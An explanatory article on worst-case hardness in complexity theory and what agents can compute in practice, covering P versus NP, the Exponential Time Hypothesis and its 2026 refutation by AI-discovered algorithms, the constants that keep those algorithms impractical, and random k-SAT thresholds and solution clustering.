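# Worst-case hardness and what real agents can compute: average-case, parameterized and approximation results

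## What a worst-case hardness theorem says

Computational complexity theory studies how much time and memory computers need to solve problems, and how those needs grow as the problems get larger. Many of its best-known results are negative, and several concern tasks that an ideally rational agent would do routinely, such as finding a plan that reaches a goal, working out how probable a hypothesis is given the evidence, and choosing a strategy against others who are also choosing well. There is a hardness theorem for each of these tasks, but it does not rule out every efficient way of doing the task, and planners, inference programs and game-playing programs do such tasks every day.

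### Instances, running time and a small formula

A computational problem is a general question, and an instance is one concrete input to it. For example, an instance of the problem of finding the shortest tour through a set of towns is a list of forty particular towns with the distances between them. The running time of an algorithm is the number of elementary steps it takes, as a function of the instance size n. It is polynomial if it is at most a constant times a fixed power of n, and exponential if it grows like 2ⁿ. At n = 100, n³ is a million, while 2ⁿ is about 10³⁰. Complexity theorists call an algorithm efficient if it runs in polynomial time, although an exponential-time algorithm can be faster on small instances.

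The central example is satisfiability, or SAT. An instance is a logical formula whose variables can each be true or false, and the problem is to decide whether some assignment of values makes the whole formula true. Formulas usually come as a list of clauses joined by "and". Each clause joins literals by "or", and a literal is a variable or its negation. Here is a formula with three variables and four clauses:

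(x or y or z) and (not x or y) and (not y or z) and (not x or not z)

If x is true, the second clause forces y to be true, the third then forces z to be true, and the fourth fails. So x must be false, which satisfies the second and fourth clauses. If z were also false, y would have to be true to satisfy the first clause and false to satisfy the third. So z must be true, and y can take either value. The formula is satisfiable, and exactly two of the eight possible assignments satisfy it.

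Trying all eight assignments would also have worked, but each additional variable doubles their number. Checking a proposed answer still takes only one pass through the clauses.

### P, NP and reductions

P is the class of problems that some algorithm solves in polynomial time. NP is the class of yes-or-no problems in which every "yes" answer has a proof that an algorithm can check in polynomial time. SAT is in NP because a satisfying assignment is such a proof. *Fifty Years of P vs. NP and the Possibility of the Impossible* (Fortnow, 2022) gives the example of deciding whether there are 300 Facebook users who are all friends with one another. Given the names of 300 users, a computer can quickly check all 44,850 pairs, but nobody knows a way to find such a group that is much better than trying every group of 300.

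A reduction connects SAT to the friendship question (technically called Clique), though the two look unrelated. A reduction is a fast translation of the instances of one problem into instances of another that preserves the answer. To translate the formula above, we draw a dot for each literal in each clause, nine in all. We then draw a line between two dots if they come from different clauses and do not contradict each other, as x and "not x" would. The formula can be satisfied exactly when there are four dots with a line between every pair. Any such group has one dot from each clause, and since no two of its literals conflict, they can all be true together, which satisfies the formula. Conversely, a satisfying assignment makes at least one literal true in every clause, and choosing one true literal per clause gives four such dots. The same translation works for formulas of any size, so a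 fast algorithm for Clique would also give a fast algorithm for SAT.

A problem is NP-hard if every problem in NP reduces to it, and NP-complete if it is also in NP. Stephen Cook proved in 1971 that SAT is NP-complete. In 1972 Richard Karp proved the same for other well-known problems, including Clique and the travelling salesman problem (finding the shortest tour), and researchers have since found tens of thousands more. Reductions can be chained, so a polynomial-time algorithm for any one of these problems would give one for every problem in NP, and P would equal NP.

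### Counting, games and the tasks of an agent

Two larger classes matter for agents. The first, #P (read "sharp P"), contains the counting versions of NP problems. For SAT, the task is to count the assignments that satisfy a formula, and the formula above has two. Counting appears to be much harder than deciding. Computational Complexity's *VP ≠ VNP* (2026) recounts Seinosuke Toda's proof that a whole hierarchy of classes built on top of NP reduces to #P. Exact Bayesian inference, which computes exact probabilities in a network of dependent variables, is #P-hard. The formula above illustrates why. If three fair coins set x, y and z, the formula is true with probability 2/8, so anyone who can compute such probabilities exactly can also count solutions.

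PSPACE is the class of problems that an algorithm can solve with a polynomial amount of memory and no limit on time. Its typical problems involve deciding who wins a game. Suppose a player who wants the formula to be true sets x, her opponent sets y, and then she sets z. She wins by making x false and z true, whatever her opponent does. If her opponent instead sets z and she sets y last, she loses, because he can give z the same value as x. Deciding who wins such games on formulas of any length is PSPACE-complete, which means that the problem is in PSPACE and every other problem in PSPACE reduces to it.

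Propositional planning is PSPACE-complete too. An instance describes the world with true-or-false facts and lists actions with preconditions and effects. The problem is to decide whether some sequence of actions reaches the goal. Tom Bylander proved this in 1994 by encoding a general-purpose computer in the actions of a planning problem, as *Intermediate Results on the Complexity of STRIPS₁¹* (2026) explains. A plan can be exponentially long, so a "yes" answer may not have a proof short enough to check quickly.

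The third task is to find a Nash equilibrium, which is a choice of strategies, one for each player, such that no player gains by changing only their own strategy. Because every finite game has an equilibrium, the task belongs to PPAD, a class of search problems whose solutions are guaranteed to exist. It is PPAD-complete, even with two players.

### What the theorem rules out

Suppose that P differs from NP. Then every algorithm for an NP-hard problem gives a wrong answer on some inputs or takes more than polynomial time on some inputs, as Roughgarden, in *Beyond the Worst-Case Analysis of Algorithms* (2020), puts it. For an algorithm that never errs, the statement with its quantifiers in order is:

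For every correct algorithm A and every polynomial p, there is an instance x on which A takes more than p(|x|) steps, where |x| is the size of x.

For each algorithm there is a bad instance, but different algorithms may have different bad instances. No single formula is hard in this sense, because some program has the right answer written into its code and prints it at once. The same holds for any finite collection of formulas, since a program can store a table of their answers. Every correct algorithm therefore has infinitely many bad instances. If it had only finitely many, adding a table of their answers would produce an algorithm with none. The theorem also has no direct bearing on the one map or formula in front of an agent, because it concerns an infinite family.

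The theorem also doesn't determine what share of instances are hard, which is the main point of the undated essay *NP-hard problems aren't always hard*. A contrived problem shows how small the share can be. Its inputs are strings of 2m bits, and the answer is "yes" if the first m bits are all zero and the rest encode a satisfiable formula, and "no" otherwise. This problem is NP-complete, because putting m zeros in front of a formula turns SAT into it. But a program that always answers "no" is wrong on at most one string in 2 to the m. With m = 50, that is less than one in a quadrillion. Nobody meets this problem in practice, and for natural problems the share of hard instances may be large or small, which NP-completeness alone doesn't determine.

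A worst-case hardness theorem rules out only an algorithm that is both correct and fast on every instance of every size.

### The assumption underneath

Even this much usually depends on unproven assumptions such as P ≠ NP, because researchers lack the tools to prove strong lower bounds outright, as the complexity theorist Lance Fortnow explained in *The Moral Hazard of Avoiding Complexity Assumptions* (Computational Complexity, 2016). Chess on boards of arbitrary size is an exception, since it provably takes exponential time under rules that let games run on indefinitely. The hardness of the agent's tasks above is conditional. For planning, it rests on P ≠ PSPACE, a safer assumption than P ≠ NP because P ≠ NP implies it. For Nash equilibria, it rests on the riskier assumption that PPAD contains problems outside P, which could be false even if P ≠ NP.

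P versus NP was still open in early December 2026, though several related questions had been settled that year. In October, OpenAI refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis, an assumption stronger than P ≠ NP about how slow SAT algorithms must be (Computational Complexity, *The Exponential Time Refutation*, 2026). This also refuted a still stronger variant, which was on Fortnow's 2016 list of assumptions that researchers were unlikely to disprove soon. On November 23, Anthropic and OpenAI both published proofs that VP ≠ VNP, an algebraic counterpart of P ≠ NP. It means that no polynomial-size circuit of additions and multiplications can compute the permanent of a matrix, which is defined like the determinant but without the minus signs.

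That does not settle the original question, because algebraic circuits may be much weaker than ordinary computation. *Computational Complexity* illustrates this with the problem of telling whether a circuit computes anything other than zero. A randomized algorithm can solve it quickly for algebraic circuits of this kind, but for ordinary logical circuits, where the question is whether any input makes the output true, the problem is NP-complete even when the circuits are very shallow.

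Aaronson and Fortnow both believe that P ≠ NP, but they disagree about how soon it will be proved. In *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen* (2026), Aaronson wrote that his confidence in P ≠ NP had dropped from 97% to 95% after the October refutation and recovered to 96% with the algebraic result. A day later, in *HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT* (2026), he added that for the first time he felt a proof was "not far". Fortnow wrote in Computational Complexity's *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears the Crown* (2026) that he does not expect to see a proof in his lifetime, by human or machine, because it would have to exclude every possible efficient algorithm. A reader replied that one could once have said the same of the Kepler conjecture on packing spheres, which has since been proved even though the proof had to exclude every possible arrangement. After 2026, forecasts that a problem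 will stay unsolved deserve less trust than they used to.

Whether P equals NP matters less to an agent than one might think. A proof that P ≠ NP would make the theorem unconditional, but the theorem would still be about the worst case. Fortnow notes that even if P ≠ NP, SAT solvers and neural networks may still do well on the instances that matter to people. Conversely, a proof that P = NP might not provide an algorithm fast enough to use, as Basu and Sabin (2026) also point out in *Rumors swirl that AI models have already cracked math secrets*.

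### Why one worst-case number can mislead

A worst-case hardness theorem measures an algorithm by its worst performance at each input size, though its performance may vary across instances of that size. Roughgarden notes several advantages of this measure. A good worst-case guarantee holds in every application, so users need not know in advance which inputs they will have. Such guarantees are also often easier to prove than the alternatives, and excellent ones exist for many basic problems, such as sorting.

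Worst-case analysis can mislead when performance varies a lot between instances of the same size. Roughgarden's clearest example is a computer's cache, a small fast memory with room for k blocks of data ("pages"). When a program requests a page that is not in the cache, the system must fetch it and evict another. Engineers favour evicting the page that has gone unused for longest, because programs tend to return to what they used recently. In practice this rule beats evicting the page that arrived first. But for every deterministic rule, there is a sequence of requests that misses every time, because each request is for the page the rule has just evicted. A planner who knew the future would miss at most one request in k on the same sequence. Both rules therefore have a worst-case miss rate of 100%, which is a poor prediction of how either performs and gives no reason to prefer the better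 one.

Worst-case analysis can be more informative when it includes a description of the data. *Beyond Worst-Case Analysis* (Roughgarden, 2018) presents a theorem by Susanne Albers and colleagues that assumes a limit on how many different pages can occur in any w consecutive requests. If the limit is about the square root of w, a cache that holds 10,000 pages and uses the least-recently-used rule misses at most 1% of requests. No deterministic rule has a better guarantee under such limits, and the first-in-first-out rule sometimes does strictly worse.

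Roughgarden complains more broadly that worst-case analysis has no model of data, or else has a "Murphy's Law" model in which an adversary picks the instance after seeing the algorithm, the same order as the quantifiers in the hardness theorem. Outside security, he considers this model a "rather paranoid and incoherent" way to think about a problem.

Some of his examples count more against hardness theorems than others. The cache example and the simplex method for linear programming show that a worst-case bound can be a poor guide to how well a particular algorithm performs, but neither involves an NP-hard problem. In clustering, almost every natural way of scoring a division of data points into groups gives an NP-hard optimization problem, yet simple algorithms regularly find the groups that people consider correct. One explanation, which Roughgarden thinks recent theory supports, is that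 clustering is hard only when it does not matter, because the hard instances have no meaningful groups to find.

### The ways out

An agent may be able to do without some of what the theorem demands, and each demand it drops opens a different way out.

An algorithm does not have to cover all input sizes to be useful. The theorem concerns how running time grows as instances get larger without limit, while any actual agent meets only instances below some size. Fortnow's 2022 article describes how the mathematician Bill Cook and his colleagues found the shortest walking tour of 49,687 British pubs and proved that no shorter one exists. The number of possible tours is roughly a three followed by 211,761 zeros. This result is consistent with NP-hardness, and it does not guarantee that another map of that size will be as manageable.

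Researchers have relaxed the requirement to cover all instances in more ways than any other. One way is to assume a probability distribution over instances and ask for good performance on average. In *Distributional Analysis*, Roughgarden (2020) finds this well suited to applications with plenty of representative data, but warns that the mathematics may be manageable only for distributions too simple to be realistic. An algorithm can also be tailored to the assumed distribution and fail on others. A more cautious variant lets an adversary choose the instance and then adds a little random noise. This helps if small changes to the bad instances are enough to make them no longer bad. A third way is to consider only instances with a particular structure, as the cache theorem does, and keep a worst-case guarantee for those.

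The last demand is an exactly correct answer. In games, an agent can replace the Nash equilibrium with a weaker solution concept, such as a correlated equilibrium, in which a shared signal recommends a move to each player and nobody gains by ignoring it. Linear programming finds one in polynomial time when the game is given as a full table of payoffs. In optimization, an agent can accept a tour somewhat longer than the shortest. How much this helps depends on the problem, because approximation can itself be NP-hard. Roughgarden notes that this is true of finding the largest group of mutual friends in a network, where it is NP-hard to come within any reasonable factor of the optimum.

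## Growth rates against the sizes agents meet

At the input sizes an agent meets, an exponential-time algorithm can be faster than a polynomial-time one. For example, 1.307ⁿ is smaller than n¹⁰ for every n from 2 to 197.

### Exponential algorithms that are fast enough

The base 1.307 comes from 3-SAT, which is SAT with three literals per clause. Majdoddin (2026), in *Lowered crossover points of Anthropic's subexponential 3-SAT algorithm*, reports that the best randomized algorithm for practical sizes runs in time 2^(0.3865n), or about 1.307ⁿ. The best deterministic algorithm takes 2^(0.4092n), or about 1.328ⁿ.

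A simple method beats trying all 2ⁿ assignments. If a clause such as (x or y or z) is satisfied, then either x is true, or x is false and y is true, or both are false and z is true. These three cases leave n − 1, n − 2 and n − 3 variables to set. If the algorithm splits each case in the same way, the total number of cases grows like 1.84ⁿ, because 1.84 is roughly the solution of c³ = c² + c + 1. Better algorithms are more elaborate, but they also save work by never looking at most assignments.

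Ignoring polynomial factors, brute force takes about 10³⁰ steps with 100 variables, the simple method 3 × 10²⁶ and the best randomized algorithm 4 × 10¹¹. At a billion steps per second, brute force would take 40 trillion years and the best algorithm seven minutes. All three running times are exponential, but they differ in the constant that multiplies n in the exponent, and that constant determines whether an agent can solve the instance.

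Even the best algorithm eventually becomes impractical, because its work doubles with every 2.6 additional variables. A formula with 200 variables would take it about six million years in the worst case.

### The Exponential Time Hypothesis

Researchers spent decades lowering the base for 3-SAT. Kovacs-Deak (2021), in *Algorithmic Lower Bounds*, lists a deterministic algorithm by Makino and colleagues that takes 1.3303ⁿ steps and a randomized one by Hertli that takes 1.308ⁿ. Each improvement left the running time exponential. In 1999 Russell Impagliazzo and Mohan Paturi proposed the Exponential Time Hypothesis (ETH), the conjecture that this would always be so:

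There is a constant c > 0 such that every algorithm for 3-SAT needs at least 2^(cn) steps on formulas with n variables.

The Strong Exponential Time Hypothesis (SETH) concerns how the difficulty of k-SAT, in which every clause has k literals, grows with k. An algorithm by Paturi and colleagues solves k-SAT in about 2 to the (n − n/k) steps. The exponent is 0.67n for k = 3 but 0.99n for k = 100, so the saving over brute force nearly disappears. SETH is the conjecture that no algorithm can avoid this, meaning that for every ε > 0 there is a k such that k-SAT cannot be solved in 2 to the (1 − ε)n steps. SETH implies ETH.

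Even if ETH had been true, an agent could not have learned much from it about a formula with 100 variables, because it does not specify c. The bound is about a billion steps if c = 0.3 but only two if c = 0.01. ETH was useful to theorists, who derived hundreds of other lower bounds from it and its variants, including bounds on parameterized algorithms and on finding approximate Nash equilibria.

### The refutation

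On October 26, 2026, OpenAI announced that one of its models had refuted ETH, and Anthropic released a refutation of its own soon afterwards. For every fixed k, both algorithms count the satisfying assignments of a k-SAT formula with n variables in

2 to the power O(n log log n / √(log n))

steps, times a polynomial in the size of the formula. The O means "at most some constant C times". Because log log n / √(log n) shrinks towards zero as n grows, the exponent eventually falls below cn for every positive c, which contradicts ETH and therefore SETH too.

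*Limits and Constants of OpenAI's Claimed ETH Refutation* (Dias and Lima, 2026) explains the main idea of OpenAI's algorithm without advanced mathematics. Suppose that 100 variables fall into two groups of 50 and no clause contains variables from both. An algorithm can then count the solutions for each group separately and multiply the two counts, which takes 2 × 2⁵⁰ trials instead of 2¹⁰⁰. Hard formulas do not split like this, because their clauses connect the variables too thoroughly. So the algorithm constructs a family of modified problems, one for each value of a number T. The original problem is the one at T = 0, and at certain other values of T the problem almost splits. The count is a polynomial in T, so the algorithm can calculate it where the problem almost splits and work back to T = 0.

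Their example is the formula (x or y) and (y or z), which five of the eight assignments satisfy. With 1 for true and 0 for false, the clause (x or y) has the score 1 − (1 − x)(1 − y), which is 1 if the clause is satisfied and 0 if not. Multiplying the scores of the two clauses and adding up over all eight assignments gives 5. The clauses share y, so the problem does not split into separate parts. Replacing y by (1 − T)y + Tz in the second clause only changes the total to 5 − 2T. At T = 1 the second clause contains only z, so the problem splits into one part with three solutions and another with one, and the total is 3 × 1 = 3. The line has slope −2, so going back from T = 1 to T = 0 raises the total from 3 to the correct count of 5.

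Computing the slope takes the most work. As T changes, the replacement for y changes at the rate z − y, which connects the two groups again. Large formulas also have too many connections to cut at once. The algorithm therefore lets clauses use summaries of other groups, such as how many of a group's variables are true, and goes through every combination of summary values. Smaller groups need more summaries, and using fewer summaries or fewer values of T means calculating more rates of change. The difficult part of the proof is keeping all of this work together well below 2ⁿ steps.

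Anthropic's algorithm turns the formula into a network of tables that share bits, and solves large networks by repeatedly reducing them to smaller ones. As Majdoddin describes it, each additional level of recursion multiplies the exponent per shared bit by about 0.71, but needs at least the square of the previous number of tables. Two more levels halve the exponent but need at least the fourth power of the original number of tables. This is why the savings grow only like the square root of log n.

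Simpler proofs followed quickly. Computational Complexity recommends Ryan O'Donnell's exposition, which aims for simplicity rather than the best bound. The consultant John D. Cook (2026) reported in *An elementary refutation of ETH* that, a month after the announcements, Noam Mazor and Rafael Pass posted an 18-page proof that they describe as elementary and self-contained.

### How large n has to be

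Suppose first that the constant C is one and the logarithms are to base 2. At n = 65,536 (2¹⁶), log n is 16, and both log log n and √(log n) are 4. The exponent is then exactly n, the same as for brute force, and it stays below n for all larger n. It falls to 0.75n at n = 2⁶⁴ and to 0.5n at n = 2²⁵⁶. It drops below the 0.3865n of the older randomized algorithm only at around 2⁵⁶⁰ variables, far more than the roughly 10⁸⁰ (about 2²⁶⁶) atoms in the observable universe.

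The constant is unlikely to be one, and a constant in an exponent matters a great deal, because doubling the exponent squares the number of steps. Dias and Lima calculated where the bound starts to beat brute force for several values of C, this time with natural logarithms, which OpenAI's paper uses:

| Constant C | Variables needed to beat 2ⁿ |
|---|---|
| 1 | 3 |
| 2 | about 10³² |
| 3 | about 10¹²⁶ |
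| 10 | about 10³⁵¹⁷ |

OpenAI's paper does not state its constant, so Dias and Lima calculated it from the proof for formulas with a limited number of clauses per variable. These formulas have a slightly better bound, without the log log n. For random 3-SAT formulas with 4.26 clauses per variable, the constant is about 600,000. With that constant, the running time the proof guarantees beats brute force only if n has more than 500 billion binary digits.

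In *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH*, Szeider calculated how large an input must be before the published algorithm does anything other than try every assignment. The version with the best bound tries every assignment on all inputs with fewer than 2 to the 131,071 variables and clauses, a number 39,457 digits long, because its recursion starts only when the base-2 logarithm of the number of variables and clauses, rounded up, reaches 2¹⁷, or 131,072. For the version in the main text, the limit is about 2 to the 10¹⁰ variables. So on any formula that a computer could store, the algorithm that refuted ETH is much slower than the older ones.

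Later work may lower these numbers, and some already has. Within days of the refutation, Majdoddin reduced the size at which Anthropic's algorithm overtakes the best earlier ones at counting solutions, for formulas with as many clauses as variables, from 2^33,858 clauses to about 2^420. For general 3-SAT, his improved estimate is still 2^(8.6 billion) variables. He also proved that a broad class of similar algorithms cannot overtake the older ones on general 3-SAT below about 2^6,000 variables, however good their constants are, so a practical speed-up would need a different idea.

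### What fell along with ETH

The new algorithms solve k-SAT, and they help with another problem only if it reduces to k-SAT without adding too many variables. Fortnow points out in Computational Complexity that they don't help with Subset Sum (deciding whether some of n given numbers add up to a target) or the travelling salesman problem. The known reductions from these problems to 3-SAT add too many variables, so the best algorithms still take roughly 2^(n/2) steps for Subset Sum and 2^n for the travelling salesman problem.

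Even a modest increase in the number of variables is enough to eliminate the saving. *Monotone Local Search with Sample-Dependent Running Times* (2026) considers graph problems whose solution has to be connected. A natural formula for connectedness uses about n log n variables. Substituting n log n for n in the new bound makes the exponent roughly n√(log n) log log n, which is larger than n. Independent Set, the problem of finding the largest group of people in a network with no two friends among them, does not have this difficulty and gets a subexponential algorithm.

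Fortnow also warns that the consequences once derived from ETH may still be true. Such a consequence usually rests on a reduction from 3-SAT to some other problem. A faster algorithm for 3-SAT does not make that problem easier unless there is also a suitable reduction in the opposite direction. Independent Set has one, and so does Clique, which is the same problem with friends and strangers exchanged. One consequence on Fortnow's list, that Clique takes exponential time in the number of people, is therefore false. *Cluster Editing in Subexponential Fixed-Parameter Time* (2026) overturned the old lower bound for Cluster Editing, the problem of turning a network into separate groups of mutual friends with as few changes as possible, but this required a new reduction.

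Many of the other lower bounds need only small changes. *ETH is Dead, Long Live SH* (Brunner, Demaine and colleagues, 2026) proposes returning to a weaker assumption that Stearns and Hunt made in 1990. In terms of 3-SAT, the assumption is that no algorithm solves the problem in 2^(n^(1−ε)) steps for any fixed ε > 0. The new algorithms are consistent with this, since their exponent eventually exceeds n^0.99, n^0.999 and every other fixed power of n below n itself. For the travelling salesman problem with n points in the plane, ETH had implied that the exponent must grow at least as fast as √n. Under the older assumption, it must still exceed n^0.49 on some arbitrarily large instances, a difference that someone planning a delivery route would not notice.

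### Shortest paths and sums of three numbers

Earlier in October 2026, *Truly Subquadratic 3SUM and Truly Subcubic APSP* (Alman and Vassilevska Williams, 2026) disproved two conjectures about much easier problems. 3SUM is the problem of deciding whether some three numbers in a list of n add up to zero, and the textbook algorithm takes about n² steps. The all-pairs shortest paths problem is to find the shortest distance between every two of a network's n points, and the textbook algorithms take about n³ steps. Researchers had conjectured that no algorithm could reduce either exponent. The paper reduced them to 1.9992 and 2.9995, with an algorithm that Anthropic's model Claude discovered and that Alman and Vassilevska Williams then simplified and strengthened.

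Both 3SUM and shortest paths reduce to the problem of finding which connections belong to a triangle in a network with relatively few connections. Researchers had taken these reductions as evidence that the triangle problem was hard. Claude found a faster algorithm for it in networks where one of three sets of points is much smaller than the others, and this time the reductions led to faster algorithms for 3SUM, shortest paths and many other problems. Claude's algorithm modifies a method for multiplying matrices to perform only the operations needed for selected entries of the product.

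ETH, SETH and these two hypotheses were all refuted within a month, and no agent became faster as a result. Lowering the exponent for shortest paths from 3 to 2.9995 reduces the number of steps by about 0.7% on a road map with a million junctions, if the constant factors are equal. Halving the number of steps would require a map with 2²⁰⁰⁰ junctions.

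## Random instances and the satisfiability threshold

An exponent such as 2.9995 still describes the worst input of each size. Researchers can study typical inputs by generating them at random, and they have taken this approach furthest with SAT.

### Random k-SAT and a counting argument

A random k-SAT formula has n variables and m clauses. To make each clause, one picks k different variables at random and negates each with probability 1/2, independently of the other clauses. The behaviour of large formulas depends mainly on the ratio of clauses to variables, α = m/n. At low ratios almost all of them are satisfiable, and at high ratios almost none are.

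A short calculation limits where the change can happen in 3-SAT. Under any fixed assignment, each literal of a random clause is false with probability 1/2, so the whole clause is false with probability 1/8. The assignment therefore satisfies all m clauses with probability (7/8)^m. There are 2ⁿ assignments, so the expected number of solutions is

2ⁿ × (7/8)^m = (2 × (7/8)^α)ⁿ.

The quantity in the outer brackets is less than 1 when α is greater than ln 2 / ln(8/7), or about 5.19. Above that ratio, the expected number of solutions shrinks exponentially as n grows. The probability that a solution exists is at most this expected number, so almost all large formulas are unsatisfiable. Many groups have found this first-moment bound independently since 1983, according to *A new upper bound for 3-SAT* (2008).

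In experiments the change happens earlier, near 4.27. Between 4.27 and 5.19, the expected number of solutions is a poor guide to whether a formula has one. With 1,000 variables and a ratio of 4.5, for example, the expected number is about 10⁴⁰, yet almost no such formula has a solution. A few formulas with an enormous number of solutions raise the average. In a typical formula that a given assignment satisfies at this ratio, about 15% of the variables can be changed individually without violating any clause. A formula that has any solution therefore usually has exponentially many.

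### Easy, hard, easy

In *Where the Really Hard Problems Are*, Cheeseman, Kanefsky and Taylor (1991) noted that typical instances of many NP-complete problems are easy, and looked for the hard ones. One problem they studied was finding a Hamilton circuit, a closed route that visits every point of a network exactly once. They varied the average number of connections per point, generated 20 random networks for each setting, and ran a backtracking search. The share of networks with a circuit jumped from almost 0 to almost 1 near ln N + ln ln N connections per point, which is about six for N = 100 points. The search took by far the most steps near this same value. Some runs there reached a preset limit, so the averages understate the peak.

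They found a similar peak for colouring a network with three colours, at about 5.4 connections per point. Before searching, they simplified each network with rules such as removing any point with fewer than three neighbours, because there is always a colour left for it. These rules alone solved every "hard" network they had constructed by hand. For the travelling salesman problem, they varied how much the lengths of the connections differed and again found a sharp change in search effort.

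Their evidence on k-SAT was weaker. Most of their random formulas became trivial after simplification, and they could produce hard ones only by translating colouring problems. They also suggested that such a transition might separate NP-complete problems from easy ones, and reported finding none for 2-SAT. Chvátal and Reed proved in 1992 that 2-SAT does have a threshold, at exactly one clause per variable. Since 2-SAT is solvable in polynomial time, a threshold is not in itself a sign of hardness.

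In 1992, David Mitchell, Bart Selman and Hector Levesque ran the Davis–Putnam procedure on random 3-SAT formulas with up to 50 variables. The procedure is a backtracking search that sets one variable at a time and, whenever a clause has only one literal left, immediately makes that literal true. The median number of recursive calls was small when the ratio of clauses to variables was low, peaked at a ratio near 4.3 and then fell again. About half of the formulas were satisfiable at the peak. Earlier reports that random SAT was easy had relied on distributions with clauses of varying length, in which hard formulas were rare.

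Instances with few clauses are easy because they have many solutions, and a search soon finds one. Instances with many clauses are easy because a wrong choice soon leads to a contradiction. Instances in between are hard because many assignments are almost solutions, and a search rules them out only late.

The pattern describes the median solving time, and the mean can look quite different. In *Easy Problems Are Sometimes Hard*, Gent and Walsh (1994) found some formulas at low ratios that took extraordinarily long to solve, although most formulas at similar ratios were easy. An early wrong choice can leave an unsatisfiable subproblem that is hard to refute, and the search must refute it before it can backtrack. These rare cases may matter more than the median to an agent with a deadline.

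### Where the threshold lies

In 1999 Ehud Friedgut proved that the change is sharp, meaning that as n grows, the probability of satisfiability falls from near one to near zero over an ever narrower range of ratios. But his theorem allowed that range to move as n grew. Ding, Sly and Sun (2014), in *Proof of the satisfiability conjecture for large k*, showed that for all sufficiently large k the range settles at a fixed value, and they found that value. Achlioptas and Vorobyev (2026), in *The random k-SAT threshold is at most the survey propagation prediction*, point out that the estimates in one half of the proof require k to be at least 3,269, which is far larger than any k that people use.

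The other cases were settled in 2026. In August, Carenini's *The Scaling Window of Random k-SAT* improved the known bound on the width of the range and then proved that a fixed threshold exists for every k ≥ 3. OpenAI published another proof shortly afterwards (family 235 in the *OpenAI Math Collection*, 2026), and Gamarnik (2026) rewrote it for human readers in *The satisfiability conjecture for random k-SAT formulas*.

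OpenAI's proof relies on frozen variables, which have the same value in every solution. If a formula on x, y and z is satisfied exactly when x is false and z is true, then x and z are frozen and y is not. Adding a clause to a satisfiable formula makes it unsatisfiable exactly when every variable in the clause is frozen at the value that makes its literal false. If f of the n variables are frozen, a random clause of k literals does this with probability (f/(2n))^k.

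We can compare one formula on n variables with two separate formulas on n/2 variables each, at the same ratio. If 20% of the variables are frozen in one half and 60% in the other, 40% are frozen overall. A new 3-SAT clause drawn from all the variables then causes a contradiction with probability 0.2³, or 0.8%. If the clause has to stay within one half, chosen by a coin toss, the probability is the average of 0.1³ and 0.3³, or 1.4%. Keeping clauses within the halves never lowers this probability, because the average of two cubes is at least the cube of the average. The single formula is therefore at least as likely to be satisfiable as the two smaller formulas are to both be satisfiable.

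This nearly shows that the threshold cannot fall as n grows. But two halves that are each satisfiable with probability 1/2 are both satisfiable with probability only 1/4. OpenAI's proof deals with this by showing that few variables are frozen on average, so random formulas with the same number of variables become contradictory after nearly the same number of clauses. For 3-SAT, the standard deviation of that number of clauses grows no faster than n^(5/6). The threshold for n variables therefore cannot fall much as n increases, and since it is also bounded above, it converges.

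Convergence alone does not determine the threshold's value. Physicists had used a method called survey propagation to predict the value for every k, and Achlioptas and Vorobyev proved that the true threshold is never higher than predicted.

| k | First-moment bound | Survey propagation prediction |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 5.19 | 4.267 |
| 4 | 10.74 | 9.932 |
| 5 | 21.83 | 21.117 |
| 7 | 88.38 | 87.785 |
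| 10 | 709.44 | 708.915 |

The simple counting argument becomes relatively more accurate as k grows, and the difference between its bound and the predicted threshold shrinks towards one half. For 3-SAT, the best lower bound given in *An upper bound of 4.268 for the random 3-SAT satisfiability threshold* (Vorobyev, 2026) is only 3.52. Panchenko (2026) notes in *The satisfiability threshold for random K-SAT and the zero-temperature Mézard-Parisi formula* that it is still open whether the prediction is exact for every k. He also proved that at any fixed ratio above the threshold, every assignment violates at least some fixed fraction of the clauses, so an agent cannot get arbitrarily close to satisfying all of them.

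### Clusters and survey propagation

The physicists' prediction came from a theory of how solutions are arranged. Bresler and Huang (2021), in *The Algorithmic Phase Transition of Random k-SAT for Low Degree Polynomials*, describe the stages. At low ratios, the solutions form one large cluster, in which small changes lead from one solution to another. At a higher ratio, the clustering threshold, they break up into exponentially many clusters, each containing a tiny fraction of the solutions. Even closer to the satisfiability threshold, a few clusters contain most of the solutions.

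For large k, clustering begins at a ratio of about 2^k ln k / k. Above this ratio, most variables in a typical solution are frozen in a looser sense than before. Such a variable may have a different value in another solution, but reaching any such solution requires changing a fixed fraction of all the variables. A search that improves an assignment by changing a few variables at a time is therefore unlikely to succeed above this ratio.

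Survey propagation estimates the probability, across clusters, that each literal is forced to be false. This estimate is called a survey. A clause sends a "warning" to one of its literals if all the others are forced to be false, since that literal must then be true. Suppose that all surveys start at 1/2. Each clause of a 3-SAT formula then sends a warning with probability 1/4. If x occurs in two clauses and "not x" in three, x receives no warning with probability (3/4)², or 0.56, and "not x" receives none with probability (3/4)³, or 0.42. After ruling out the contradictory case in which both receive warnings, x is forced to be false with probability 0.44, forced to be true with probability 0.25, and free with probability 0.32. The next round uses these values, and the process repeats until they settle. The settled values give an estimate of the number of clusters, and the predicted threshold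 is where the logarithm of that number reaches zero.

A search algorithm can use the same numbers to find the variable with the strongest bias. It sets that variable, simplifies the formula and repeats. In experiments, Alfredo Braunstein, Marc Mézard and Riccardo Zecchina used this method to solve random 3-SAT formulas with up to a million variables at ratios around 4.2, very close to the threshold.

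### Solutions that no known algorithm finds

That success does not carry over to large k. The best algorithm proven to work in polynomial time is Fix, which Amin Coja-Oghlan published in 2010. It reaches a ratio of about 2^k ln k / k, where clustering begins, while solutions exist up to about 2^k ln 2. For k = 100, the second ratio is 15 times the first. Search guided by survey propagation provably fails at about the ratio where Fix's guarantee ends, and Davis–Putnam-type backtracking searches already need exponential time at a constant multiple of 2^k/k.

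Such failures concern particular algorithms. To rule out whole classes, researchers use the overlap gap property. A problem has this property if any two of its good solutions are either very similar or very different, with no pairs at intermediate distances. In its basic form the argument goes as follows:

1. Take a random formula and replace its clauses one at a time until none of the originals remain. This gives a chain of formulas, each almost identical to the next.
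2. Prove that, with high probability, no two solutions are at an intermediate distance from each other, even if they belong to different formulas in the chain.
3. Run the algorithm on every formula in the chain. If it is stable, which means that a small change in its input causes only a small change in its output, each answer is close to the one before.
4. The first and last formulas are unrelated, so their answers are far apart. Somewhere along the chain, an answer must be at an intermediate distance from the first one. No such pair of solutions exists, so the algorithm must have failed on some formula.

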